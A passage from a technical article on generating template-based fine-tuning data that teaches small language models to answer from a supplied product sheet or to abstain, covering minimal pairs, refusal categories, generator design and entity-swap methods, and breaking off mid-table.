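# Template-generated training data for grounding and refusal in small language models

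## What template-generated training data is and what it is meant to teach

Template-generated training data consists of examples that a computer program writes for training a language model. The program inserts values from lists (fills) into gaps in fixed sentences (templates), then uses rules to work out the correct response to each combination. It can produce thousands of examples in seconds, without anyone having to write or mark them individually. Developers use this data to teach small models narrow habits, such as answering from a supplied document when it contains the answer and declining when it does not.

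### Small language models and why people run them

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Its size is usually measured by counting its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. There is no agreed limit on the size of a small model. Published definitions put it at roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, according to *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026), or go by whether a model runs at a usable speed on consumer hardware. *Less Is More* (2026) sets it at 3 billion. Here, "small" means up to about 8 billion parameters, which is only a convention.

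The plainest reason to deploy a small language model is that it takes fewer resources to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes a tenth to a thirtieth as much time, energy and computation as serving one of 70 to 175 billion. It is a position paper in favour of small models, so its estimate may favour them, but it is unsurprising that they need less. Another reason is privacy. Clinical notes contain protected health information, and *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) notes that sending them to an outside service involves institutional review, contractual safeguards and regulatory compliance. A model that runs inside the clinic avoids much of this. Some models run on the user's own device, such as Gemini Nano, which already ships with Google's Chrome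 browser for local summaries, according to *As We May Search* (2026).

Shaw, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *STILTS-NLI*, fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model to write commands for an astronomy program, partly for control, so that no provider's update could change how the model behaved. Fine-tuning took about half an hour on a single graphics card, and the model runs on a typical laptop.

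Small models are less reliable than large ones, and they also make different kinds of mistakes. *Less Is More* describes small models that produce correctly formatted data with wrong values, or that translate field names into the language of the output.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a university chatbot, built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, that answers students' questions about postponing exams. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds passages in the policy documents and gives them to the model. The chatbot was designed to give a fixed refusal when no passage scored above 0.3 for similarity to the question, but the lowest score the team observed was 0.505. Every question that reached the search therefore returned six passages, and the fixed refusal was never used. This left the decision to decline to the model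 and its written instructions, and template-generated training data is meant to improve that decision.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A new language model has learnt only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on prompts paired with the responses it should give. The training software joins each prompt and response into one sequence, and the model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the wanted tokens more probable.

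Usually only the response counts. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, as

$$L = -\sum_i \delta_i \log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$-th token, $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives it, and $\delta_i$ is 1 for tokens of the response and 0 for everything else. The model reads the prompt but gets no credit or penalty for predicting it. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a commercial model from the company Cohere, describes the same practice, and so does *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models for mathematics in Bangla.

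In template data, a record may contain a page of product details, but the training loss is computed only on the response, which is a sentence or two drawn from a short list.

An, Kim and Kim trained models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on responses alone, without the prompts. The responses came from general-purpose datasets written by people or large models, not from templates. The models still followed instructions, and human raters accepted 84% of the responses from a 2-billion-parameter model and 90% from a 9-billion-parameter model in the same family. When the training responses included refusals that gave reasons, the models also refused unsafe requests at a rate close to that of models trained with the requests included. An, Kim and Kim conclude that models learn to process instructions before fine-tuning begins. If so, a modest set of template examples has a fair chance of working,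 because the model can already read a product sheet and only needs to acquire the habit of doing so. The results also imply, less comfortably, that a model can learn a way of responding from data that never ties the response to a prompt.

The convention of ignoring prompt tokens in the loss may not be the best one. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 525 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three general instruction datasets, varying the weight on prompt and response tokens. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, the conventional setting never had the best average score. The best setting beat it by about 6.6% on average, with gains from under 1% to 20%. Some of that gain must come from choosing the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks used to measure it, and none of the five benchmarks tested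 grounding or abstention. The researchers suspect that full weight on the response encourages a model to memorise response patterns, which is relevant to template data because its responses are far more repetitive than those in the datasets they used.

### A training record and its minimal pair

Here is a complete record about a fictional camping lantern. The system instruction is fixed text that an assistant's operator places before every question.

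| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| System instruction | Answer only from the product sheet. If the sheet does not contain the answer, say so. |
| Passage | Product: Tarn 40 camping lantern. Weight: 310 g. Battery: 4,400 mAh, rechargeable. Run time on high: 9 hours. Warranty: 2 years. |
| Question | How long does the Tarn 40 run on high? |
| Response | The Tarn 40 runs for 9 hours on high. |

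The product name, weight, battery capacity, run time and warranty are values inserted into a template. A trivial rule produces the response by copying the run time into the answer template.

To make the second record, the program deletes one line from the sheet and applies a different rule. The instruction and the question stay the same.

| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Passage | Product: Tarn 40 camping lantern. Weight: 310 g. Battery: 4,400 mAh, rechargeable. Warranty: 2 years. |
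| Response | The product sheet does not give the run time of the Tarn 40 on high. |

The two records form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the detail that changes the correct response. Because the question is identical in both, the model can't choose a response from its wording and has to check the sheet for the run time. The second record still includes the battery capacity, which a model could use to make a reasonable guess, so the record also trains the model not to guess. The response is limited to what the sheet leaves out. Claiming that the lantern has no high setting would be a premise denial, an unsupported claim that the thing in question does not exist.

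### Grounding, abstention and the two ways to get refusal wrong

The first record teaches grounding, which means giving only answers that the supplied text supports. A grounded answer can still be wrong. If the sheet contained a misprint and listed 90 hours, the grounded answer would be 90 hours. Three human raters scored the university chatbot's answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 for both groundedness and correctness. Farinas and colleagues report averages of 1.632 for groundedness and 1.240 for correctness. On the ten questions about exam deferral, the answers averaged a perfect 2.000 for groundedness but 1.367 for correctness, so they stayed within the documents but were not all fully correct.

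The second record teaches abstention, which means declining because the answer is neither in the supplied text nor known to the model. A safety refusal means declining because the request is harmful, whether or not the sheet contains the answer. For example, the assistant should refuse to explain how to make the lantern's battery catch fire in another passenger's luggage. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls every refusal to answer an abstention, whatever the reason. The distinction is useful to anyone who writes a generator, because teaching the two behaviors takes very different examples.

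Over-refusal is declining a request that the model should have answered. A model that declines everything never makes an ungrounded claim, but it is useless. The survey cites several studies in which fine-tuning on examples of abstention made models more conservative and increased mistaken refusals. Tests therefore need both answerable and unanswerable questions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of each, so a model that always refuses is right only half the time. In one part of the benchmark, the unanswerable questions are existing questions with random nouns replaced by invented concepts, the kind of substitution a template generator makes.

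### What settles the correct response

Whether a model should answer can depend on the supplied text, a policy, or what the model already knows. Wen and colleagues similarly consider whether the query is answerable, whether it fits human values, and whether the model has grounds for confidence. In their formal scheme, a clear failure on any one of these is enough for the model to abstain.

A generator controls all the text in the product sheet it creates, so a rule can determine with certainty whether the sheet includes the run time.

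Whoever runs the assistant sets its policy. An operator might want the assistant to discuss only the operator's products, or to decline harmful requests. A generator can encode such a policy by attaching the required response to each category of request, but any flaws in the policy will carry over into the training data.

A template generator has no information about what the model already knows. If a question about a minor film comes with no document, a model of 8 billion parameters may know the answer where one of 1 billion does not, so the same question needs an answer in one model's training set and an abstention in the other's. The only way to find out which is needed is to test the model. *R-Tuning* (2023) first identifies the training questions that lie beyond what the particular model knows, then builds a dataset in which those questions have refusals as their targets. *Do Retrieval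 Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) extends this procedure to models that read retrieved passages, choosing an answer or a refusal according to the model's state of knowledge. Whether this kind of refusal carries over to new subjects is unsettled. *R-Tuning* reports that it does, but the survey cites later work in which abstention transferred poorly across domains and models.

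Invented products avoid part of the problem. No model can have learnt the run time of a lantern that does not exist, so the correct response depends only on the sheet. But such records don't cover the harder case, where the sheet lacks a fact that the model happens to know. The lantern example handles that case with a policy, the instruction to answer only from the sheet. A builder who wants the model to fall back on its own knowledge has to test that knowledge first.

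### From simulated worlds to model-written data

The best-known predecessor of the method is bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks from Facebook's AI laboratory. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) describes how the tasks are generated from a simulated world, like a text adventure game, in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. As the simulation runs, the program writes statements, questions and answers together. It records the state of the world, so it can compute the answer to a question such as where the football is. A simple grammar adds variety by replacing "get" with "picked up", "grabbed" or "took". The vocabulary is about 150 words, and the simulation typically has four characters, six locations and three objects.

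One of the bAbI tasks is a precursor to abstention training. The text states that John is either in the classroom or the playground, and the correct answer to "Is John in the classroom?" is "maybe". The memory network of the time, a small neural network that predates today's language models, got 59% of these questions right after training on 1,000 examples. An extended version reached 98%. Because the training and test questions came from the same simulator, the 98% shows command of the simulator's English and not much more. Weston and colleagues said that the tasks complement real data and do not replace it. A decade later, *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) still used bAbI, and noted that the dataset's limited vocabulary and set of entities may limit how far learning from it generalises.

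Large language models can also write training examples. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started from 175 hand-written tasks and prompted GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, to write more. This produced some 52,000 instructions and 82,000 worked instances for about $600. The results were far more varied than templates could produce, but many contained errors. When one of the researchers checked 200 instances, 58% had an acceptable output and 54% were valid in every part.

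When GPT-3 made examples for classification tasks by writing the input first, the inputs leaned towards one label. For a task on spotting grammatical errors, for instance, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore had it write the label first and then a matching input. A template generator also sets the label before it produces the input.

Pure template data comes entirely from templates, value lists and rules. Model-written data comes from a language model and may then be filtered. In hybrid data, a program sets the facts and the correct response, and a language model rewords the question or writes the passage around the facts. The response is guaranteed to be correct only if the language model doesn't change those facts.

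### Why builders like templates, and what they give up

That guarantee is the main reason to use templates. In the lantern pair, nobody has to judge whether the response is right, because the program either put the run time in or took it out. A mistake in a rule is repeated across thousands of examples, but correcting the rule fixes them all. In Self-Instruct, where 58% of sampled outputs were judged correct, the errors arose separately, so no single correction would fix them.

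The examples also cost almost nothing. Ten wordings of a question, eight product attributes and 500 invented names give 40,000 records, and deleting the relevant line from each sheet gives 40,000 more. The larger saving over model-written data is in checking, because model-written data is also inexpensive to generate. Self-Instruct's instances cost under a cent each, even at 2022 prices.

A builder can also vary one factor while holding the others fixed, which is rarely possible with natural text. The factor might be the length of the sheet, the position of the fact, or the presence of a distractor (a related passage that does not contain the answer). For example, Weston and colleagues suggested moving the relevant statements closer to the question to separate a system's memory from its reasoning.

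The builder gives up variety. Those 80,000 records contain ten ways of asking, and a model may learn the wordings instead of the rule. Shaw and colleagues ran into this problem by accident when they asked several commercial chat models for training examples. When asked for more than 20 at a time, the newer models wrote a Python script that cycled through the arguments of each command, which was in effect a template generator. It covered the commands well, but the requests it produced had little of the variety with which people describe a task. The team instead trained on examples from Google's NotebookLM, whose phrasing they found more natural.

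## Writing the generator: categories, templates and computed answers

A generator can attach a correct response only to situations its builder has described in advance, so the builder lists those situations before writing any templates. For each one, the builder records a condition, the response it calls for, and whether a program alone can check the condition.

### The category table

This table covers an assistant that answers from product sheets like the one for the Tarn 40 lantern.

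| Category | Condition | Correct response | Can a rule assign the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | The sheet has a line for the attribute asked about | Give the value | Yes |
| Stated fact with distractor | The passage also contains another product's sheet | Give the value for the right product | Yes |
| Comparison | The question asks whether a value is above or below some figure | Yes or no, with the value | Yes |
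| Missing line | The sheet covers the product but not the attribute | Say that the sheet does not give it | Yes |
| Wrong product | The sheet covers only a different product | Say that the sheet does not cover this one | Yes |
| Conflict | Two lines give different values for the attribute | Report both values | Yes |
| False premise | The question assumes a value that the sheet contradicts | Correct the value | Yes |
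| Incomplete question | The passage has several sheets and the question names no product | Ask which product is meant | Yes |
| Unsupported request | The task needs an ability that the assistant lacks, such as phoning the maker | Say that the assistant cannot do it | Yes, given a list of abilities |
| Opinion | The answer depends on taste | Say so, and give the stated value | No, a person labels the template |
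| Humanising question | The question treats the assistant as a person | Say that it is a program, and give the stated value | No, a person labels the template |
| Harmful request | The operator's policy forbids helping | Refuse | No, a person labels the template |

For the first eight rows, the program can determine the label from data it already has. For unsupported requests, it also needs a list of what the assistant can do. When the operator connects the assistant to something new, such as a stock database, that list goes out of date and the builder has to regenerate the examples of unsupported requests.

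For opinions, humanising questions and harmful requests, the program only copies a judgement the template's writer made. "Is the Tarn 40 light?" is normally an opinion question. If the operator decides that any lantern under 400 g counts as light, it becomes a comparison.

The wording of the response needs as much care as the condition. Wen and colleagues list five ways a model can abstain: it can say that it cannot help, dispute the question, set out several views without choosing one, answer cautiously with a disclaimer, or say that it lacks the knowledge. Using one stock refusal for every row puts false statements into the training data. For example, "The sheet does not give the weight" is false when the sheet gives the weight and the customer has misremembered it.

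The table has no row for facts that are missing from the sheet but that the model can still state correctly, because the program cannot identify those facts.

### CoCoNot's categories as templates

Much of this scheme resembles CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply carry out. *The Art of Saying No* (Brahman and colleagues, 2024) presented the dataset when most research on refusal still dealt with safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) draws test prompts from five of CoCoNot's categories: incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate, humanising and safety requests.

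Templates suit incomplete requests best, since the program only has to leave something out. They also suit unsupported requests, where the program can fill a slot from a list of actions the assistant cannot perform. A template can also produce any number of indeterminate requests, which have no settled answer ("Is the colour of the Tarn 40 nice?"), but its author has decided in advance that the question is a matter of taste.

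Humanising requests are easy to label, but it is hard to generate many varied ones from a template. Swapping one product for another in "Have you taken the Tarn 40 camping?" adds very little variety, and a question about the assistant's childhood needs a new template. Templates can also be used to write harmful requests, as in the multilingual set MSafeTemp, but people often disguise such requests, and a template covers only the disguises its author thought of.

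*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes CoCoNot as about 1,000 prompts, most of them written by language models. The prompts are not template data, so a builder can borrow the categories but will find few ready-made templates. Brahman and colleagues also used their data for training. Wen and colleagues report that updating all of a model's weights led to over-refusal and the loss of general abilities, and that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged, eased both problems.

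The newer scheme in *AbstentionBench* has six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective questions, underspecified context and underspecified intent. The last two are worth separating in a generator because they call for different responses. Context is underspecified when the passage lacks a detail, as when the program deletes the lantern's run time. The assistant should then report the gap, since clarifying the question won't restore the deleted line. Intent is underspecified when the question lacks a detail, as when a customer asks "How heavy is it?" over three product sheets. The assistant should then ask which product the customer means.

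A rule can label some of these scenarios even for natural questions. Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable maths and science problems by copying existing ones and deleting everything before the final question. They treated a question about current facts as unanswerable if the answer had changed after the model's training data ended, which a program can check by comparing the two dates.

Any set of refusal categories has overlaps. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted refusals into 16 categories, some for things a model cannot do and some for things it should not do. They gave up on making the categories mutually exclusive because a request can always fit more than one. For example, a text-only model asked for an obscene picture can decline both because it cannot make pictures and because the content is obscene.

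A generator needs a rule for which response comes first in these cases, or a check that prevents them. If a customer asks for help lying to buyers about a weight that isn't on the sheet, the safety refusal should take precedence. Otherwise the missing weight would appear in the training data as the only reason not to help.

von Recum and colleagues also dropped one category from their synthetic data, refusals that result from a developer's instructions. A developer could forbid anything at all, so they judged the category too open-ended to synthesise. A builder with a single operator in mind does not have this difficulty. The product-sheet assistant has one fixed system instruction, and the program can test each question against it.

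### The algorithm

With the table in place, the program itself is short.

```
n = 0
repeat until every category has reached its quota:
    n = n + 1, and seed the random draws with n
    category = one that is still below its quota
    record   = a product and an attribute that the category allows
    question = a template from the category's pool, filled from the record
    edited   = the record, changed as the category requires
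    passage  = the edited record, printed as a product sheet
    response = the category's rule, applied to the edited record
    if a check fails, or the set already has this passage and question:
        discard the example
    else:
        save it with its category, template number and n
```

Suppose the program draws the false-premise category, the Tarn 40 and its weight. The template reads "I read that the {attribute} of the {product} is {wrong value}. Why is that?" and the program draws 450 g as the wrong value. This category needs no edit to the product sheet, so the sheet is complete and gives 310 g. The rule produces "The product sheet gives the weight of the Tarn 40 as 310 g, not 450 g." The program must check that the wrong value differs from the one on the sheet. If it drew 310 g, the customer's premise would be true and the response would wrongly treat it as false.

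The program must generate both the passage and the response from the edited record. In a missing-line example, it deletes the run time and then prints the sheet. If the rule still read the original record, the response would state a run time of 9 hours that isn't on the sheet, and the training data would teach the model to make up facts. This bug is easy to introduce and hard to notice because the output still looks plausible.

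Other checks depend on the category. After a deletion, the program should search the rest of the sheet for the deleted value, because a remaining description such as "nine hours of light" would leave the question answerable. A comparison needs a threshold that differs from the true value. In every category, the program should reject any text with an unfilled slot.

Removing duplicates can make the loop run forever. With six templates, 40 products and five attributes, the stated-fact category has only 1,200 possible examples, so the loop can never fill a quota of 1,500. The program therefore needs a limit on attempts.

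Logging each example's template number and seed takes one line of code. A reviewer who finds a broken sentence can use the template number to find every other example from the same template. The builder can also use it to keep chosen templates out of training and test on them instead. The seed lets the program rebuild a single example without running everything before it, as long as the duplicate check does not affect the draws.

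### Typed slots, agreement errors and impossible combinations

Each slot needs a type, or the program will generate questions such as whether a lantern's colour is more than 500 g. One well-documented system of typed slots is *RINGSQL* (Sterbentz, Cushing and colleagues, 2026), which generates training pairs consisting of a question and a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. The query serves as the computed response, because the program builds it from the same template as the question.

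One of their templates asks whether one thing happened before another. Its main slot accepts only attributes that are dates, so in a database of songs it could take the release date but not the title. Slots are also numbered. The date slot has the number 0 in both halves of the comparison, so the program fills both with the same attribute. The two song slots have different numbers, so the program draws each song separately. Without the numbering, the program could compare one song's release date with another's recording date.

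The order in which a template's slots are filled also matters. Sterbentz and colleagues first choose the kind of thing (songs), then an attribute that songs have, and finally a value sampled from the database. Sampling real values keeps the comparisons plausible. For the product sheets, the program should likewise choose comparison thresholds from weights near the true one. If it drew them evenly between 0 and 10,000 g, nearly every camping lantern would weigh less than the threshold, and the model could score well by always answering that the lantern weighs less.

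Templates also produce many smaller errors in grammar. A template with "weighs" works for "the Tarn 40" but produces "the headphones weighs", and one written for a two-year warranty produces "1 years" when the value changes. To prevent this, the record can store whether the product name is plural, which article it takes, and the value as a finished phrase such as "1 year". Printing each template once with a plural product and once with a value of one also helps, and for 72 templates that means reading 144 sentences. Errors in responses deserve attention first, because the training loss is usually computed only on the response.

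Some combinations make no sense even with the right types. A mains-powered lamp has no battery, so its sheet has no line for battery capacity. The program would treat the line as missing and answer that the sheet does not give the capacity, which is true but rather misleading. "The lamp has no battery" is more helpful, but it is an unsupported premise denial unless the sheet shows that the lamp runs on mains power. The record therefore needs three states for each attribute (a value, not stated, not applicable), and the sheet has to print "Battery: none" when a battery is not applicable.

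### Quotas

If the program drew categories at random and discarded failures, the categories with the strictest checks would end up smallest. For example, the checks reject every comparison that involves a colour. Setting a quota for each category and counting only accepted examples towards it prevents this imbalance.

von Recum and colleagues fixed the same number of examples for each main category and divided it equally among the category's subtypes, giving any remainder to the first few subtypes, one each. Their taxonomy has 992 of these subtypes, and a language model wrote the examples, which they used to train classifiers that recognise kinds of refusal. The arithmetic carries over directly to templates. A quota of 1,000 for a category with six templates gives 166 examples per template with four left over, so four templates produce 167 and two produce 166.

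Equal quotas suit a classifier that must recognise every category, but they are a questionable default for an assistant. Only three of the twelve categories in the table call for a plain answer, so three quarters of the training examples would decline, correct or qualify something, even though customers mostly ask ordinary questions.

### 14,400 prompts from 72 wordings

Suppose that each of the 12 categories has six question templates of its own, and that the lists hold 40 products and five attributes: weight, battery capacity, run time, warranty and colour. The number of possible prompts is

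$$12 \times 6 \times 40 \times 5 = 14{,}400$$

There are $12 \times 6 = 72$ wordings, so each occurs 200 times. The first figure, 14,400, is slightly too high because colours cannot be above or below anything. Removing those $6 \times 40 = 240$ comparisons leaves 14,160, and lamps without batteries may reduce the total further.

The 72 wordings are a better measure of variety than the 14,400 prompts. Forty more products would double the prompts to 28,800 without adding a new way to ask. Halving the products to 20 and writing 12 templates per category would keep the total at 14,400 but double the wordings to 144. Copying a value from the sheet into the response works the same way for every product, so a forty-first product probably teaches the model little new. A new wording shows the model another way a question can refer to a line of the sheet, and customers will use wordings that no template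 contains.

Templates that have to fit every attribute are especially narrow. They can't use verbs like "weigh" or "last", so they use wording like "What is the {attribute} of the {product}?", and few customers would ask about a warranty that way. Separate templates for each attribute take longer to write, but the questions sound much more natural.

If each of the 72 wordings belonged to only one category, the model could recognise the category from the wording and ignore the sheet. Five of the categories can share their questions: stated facts, stated facts with a distractor, missing lines, wrong products and conflicts. When their 30 templates are pooled, any of these questions can require any of the five responses, depending on the passage. Pooling also raises the number of possible prompts to 38,400 without adding any wordings, which is another reason to give that number little weight.

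Sterbentz and colleagues provide some evidence on how variety affects accuracy when the number of examples is fixed. They used two sources of query structures: fixed templates, and small generators that vary the number of attributes and of links between tables. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on 4,000 examples from each source alone, and on 4,000 from both together. Averaged over three tests of database questions, the model scored 72.8% with both sources, 71.2% with the generators alone and 64.7% with the fixed templates alone. It scored about 68.3% before this training, so the fixed templates alone made it worse. The fixed templates also target more specialised and complex queries, so lack of variety may not be the whole explanation.

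### Templates from real questions

At the other extreme, *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) built about 18 million templates from real queries collected from search engines, forums and chat logs. A 1-billion-parameter model replaced the specific parts of each query with gaps, each labelled with a short description of what belongs there. The system then matched templates to web documents by similarity of meaning, and a 3-billion-parameter model filled the gaps and answered mostly with excerpts from the document. About 5% of that model's training examples taught it to produce nothing when a template and a document did not fit together, much as the product-sheet program discards impossible combinations. Another model scored the results and removed the weak ones. The data is hybrid throughout, because language models handled every step that a value list and a rule would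 handle in a pure generator.

The system used 4.3 million of the templates to produce about 1.08 billion instructions from a large collection of web documents. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the instructions, while each wording in the product-sheet set accounts for 1.4% of the prompts, at least 15 times as much. Average reuse is similar, though, at roughly 250 instructions per template and 200 prompts per wording. The two sets differ in how many kinds of question they contain, so reuse is not a fault in itself.

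Adding documents brought in new templates only slowly. Patel and colleagues fitted the number of different templates used, $y$, to the number of documents, $x$:

$$y = 16{,}891 \cdot x^{0.24}$$

By this formula, doubling the number of documents adds only 18% more templates, so it takes about 18 times as many documents to double the number of templates. The formula fits loosely at full scale. At the reported average of about three instructions per document, 1.08 billion instructions would come from about 360 million documents, for which the formula gives 1.9 million templates instead of 4.3 million. The slow growth makes sense, though, because new documents mostly match templates that earlier ones already used.

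Models with 1.8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on this data, scored 33.0% on a mixed set of benchmark questions, compared with 24.0% for models trained on the original documents. The data's format and filtering also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having many templates. The experiment tested general training, not refusal.

Even so, a small builder can borrow the method. Someone with 200 customer emails can replace the product and attribute in each question with slots by hand in a day or two. The resulting templates contain phrasings the builder would not have thought of, including abrupt and misspelt ones.

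### Templates, rewording or free generation

A builder without customer emails can use a language model to vary the questions, either by having it reword ones the program has already filled in or by letting it write them freely.

Sterbentz and colleagues compared these options on the same 3-billion-parameter model. All the versions used the same SQL queries, so even the freely written questions had computed responses. The scores are the percentage of questions for which the trained model's query returned the right result. BIRD consists of questions about large databases. Spider-Syn and Spider-Realistic test whether a model can handle questions that do not use the database's own terms.

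| Training questions | BIRD | Spider-Syn | Spider-Realistic | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.46 | 66.05 | 70.08 | 67.96 |
| Templates only | 52.87 | 68.47 | 71.26 | 69.99 |
| Free generation from the query | 47.39 | 73.11 | 75.39 | 71.22 |
| Reworded templates | 51.43 | 72.53 | 74.61 | 71.85 |
| Reworded templates, with sample questions as a guide | 53.13 | 72.24 | 73.62 | 72.70 |

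Rewording with samples has the best average, 72.7% against 71.2% for free generation. The gap is larger on BIRD. The paper gives it as 5.74 points in one sentence and 5.48 in another, but the scores support 5.74.

The averages don't show that the ranking of the methods depends on the test. On BIRD, plain templates did almost as well as the best version, while free generation did no better than no training. Sterbentz and colleagues suggest that freely written questions fail to capture everything in a complex query, so the model learns from mismatched pairs. On the two tests of unfamiliar phrasing, free generation did best and plain templates did worst among the trained versions. Templates kept the pairs correct, free generation varied the language, and rewording got most of both benefits.

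The advantage of rewording is less certain than the headline result suggests. The sample questions came from Spider, and five of the six tests are Spider or variants of it, so the models may have learnt the tests' style from them. Without the samples, rewording beats free generation by only 0.6 points. Sterbentz and colleagues trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards queries that return the right result, and supervised fine-tuning on the same data gave inconsistent results. None of the tests involved declining to answer.

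Free generation also makes grounding and refusal examples harder to check. Shaw and colleagues let chat models write both the requests and the commands for their astronomy assistant, and could at least test the commands' syntax automatically. Of 7,270 pairs, 3,056 failed at first. They repaired 2,014 of the failures, many with a single search-and-replace pattern for missing quotation marks, and discarded the rest. They did not check systematically whether each request matched its command. A refusal has no syntax to test, so a person would have to read the sheet and the question to judge whether declining was right.

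Free generation may not produce the variety that justifies its cost. A builder who asks a newer chat model for a large batch may get text that the model produced with a looping script, as Shaw and colleagues did. That text still comes from templates, but ones the builder didn't write. The builder would notice this by requesting smaller batches or checking how the model produced the text.

Rewording is the better choice for most product-sheet data, but it can change which label is correct. "How long does the Tarn 40 run on high?" might become "How long does the Tarn 40 last?", which could refer to the warranty or to the lantern's lifespan. A reworded false-premise question might lose the false value. The program can check that the product name and any figures are still present, but it cannot easily detect a change of meaning.

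It makes sense to reword the templates before filling them, although Sterbentz and colleagues reworded filled questions. Twenty rewordings of each of the 72 templates give 1,440 new templates, few enough for one person to read and correct. Rewording all 14,400 filled prompts would produce more variety, but hardly anyone would read them all.

Von Recum and colleagues had their synthetic requests altered in 14 ways, including removing punctuation, adding spelling mistakes, using slang and turning questions into statements. Some changes of this kind need no language model, since a few lines of code can remove question marks, drop capitals and swap neighbouring letters. These edits make questions look more like what people type on a phone, but they add no new way of asking. The program should apply them at the same rate in every category and leave product names and figures unchanged.

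## Making examples that teach a model to answer from the supplied text

A template generator can produce thousands of correct answers without teaching a model to read the supplied text, because the model can get them right in other ways. It may recall the fact from earlier training, guess a common value, or copy the only number in the text. Whoever builds the dataset has to design examples in which these methods fail.

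### Invented facts

The Tarn 40 lantern is invented, so a model can only get its run time from the sheet. The alternative is to use real facts that the model doesn't know, but these are hard to identify. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) examined an earlier method that treats a question as beyond a model's knowledge unless the model answers it correctly every time. They used the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia because its training text is public, and found the answers to 94.7% of the questions that the method labelled unanswerable in that text. A model may not recall everything it was trained on, but memory might still help it with many examples chosen using those labels.

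Invented facts can also become familiar during training. With 40 products and five attributes there are only 200 facts, and the 14,400 prompts counted earlier ask about each of them 72 times. If the Tarn 40 always weighs 310 g, the model can learn the weight and ignore the sheet. The generator should therefore draw new values for every record:

| Passage | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Product: Tarn 40. Weight: 310 g. | How heavy is the Tarn 40? | The Tarn 40 weighs 310 g. |
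| Product: Tarn 40. Weight: 545 g. | How heavy is the Tarn 40? | The Tarn 40 weighs 545 g. |

The values also need a reasonable spread. If nearly every sheet gives a two-year warranty, the model can answer "2 years" without looking.

The same idea works for longer texts. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, built synthetic web-style documents about fictional events, with questions, to study how models memorise facts. They also describe how hard it is to make such documents realistic. *MemoReason* (2026) tests models on fictitious passages alongside factual and partly altered ones. If a model does worse on the fictitious passages, it was probably relying partly on memory for the factual ones.

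Some synthetic data is meant to do the opposite and teach the model facts to remember. *It's All Training* (2026) therefore bases every fact in its training set on a real Wikipedia passage.

### Swapped entities

An entity swap replaces the answer in a real record with another of the same type, so that the text disagrees with the model's memory. Invented facts don't teach a model how to handle this disagreement, because it has no memory of those facts.

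| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Passage | Country: France. Capital: Lyon. Currency: euro. |
| Question | What is the capital of France? |
| Response | The entry gives the capital of France as Lyon. |

Suppose a training example supplies an entry that says Lyon is the capital of France, then asks what the capital is. A model that answers from memory will say Paris, so training on this example pushes it towards the text. The target response says that the entry gives Lyon as the capital, without asserting that this is true.

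The usual procedure comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took existing questions with passages and used software to find answers that were people, dates, numbers, organisations or places. Their program then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage. In one example, it replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", so the passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917.

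Longpre and colleagues graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind of swap. Of those that swapped in another answer from the same dataset, 84% were fluent and 82% were correct, compared with 98% and 91% for the original text. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), a survey, describes entity substitution as the most popular way to test models on conflicting knowledge, but notes that it can damage the grammar of the passage.

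To measure how often a model fell back on memory, Longpre and colleagues took the questions it had answered correctly before the swap and calculated

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of swapped examples on which the model gave the original answer and $p_s$ the share on which it gave the new one. They fine-tuned models from Google's T5 family on one of the datasets. On questions whose answers the models had seen in training, the ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. The smallest models therefore had the least memory to overcome.

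They then added swapped passages to a T5 model's training data, enlarging it by about a quarter. On new questions with familiar answers, the ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, so training on swapped passages also helped the model read unaltered ones. However, the ratio leaves out cases where the model gives neither answer, which were common before this training. A model that has stopped reciting can therefore have a low ratio and still read the passage badly.

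### Passages that do not help

In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) also wanted models to ignore passages that don't answer the question. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), pairs four kinds of passage with different targets.

| Passage | Target response |
|---|---|
| Contains the answer | The true answer, labelled as coming from the context |
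| Altered | The altered answer, labelled in the same way |
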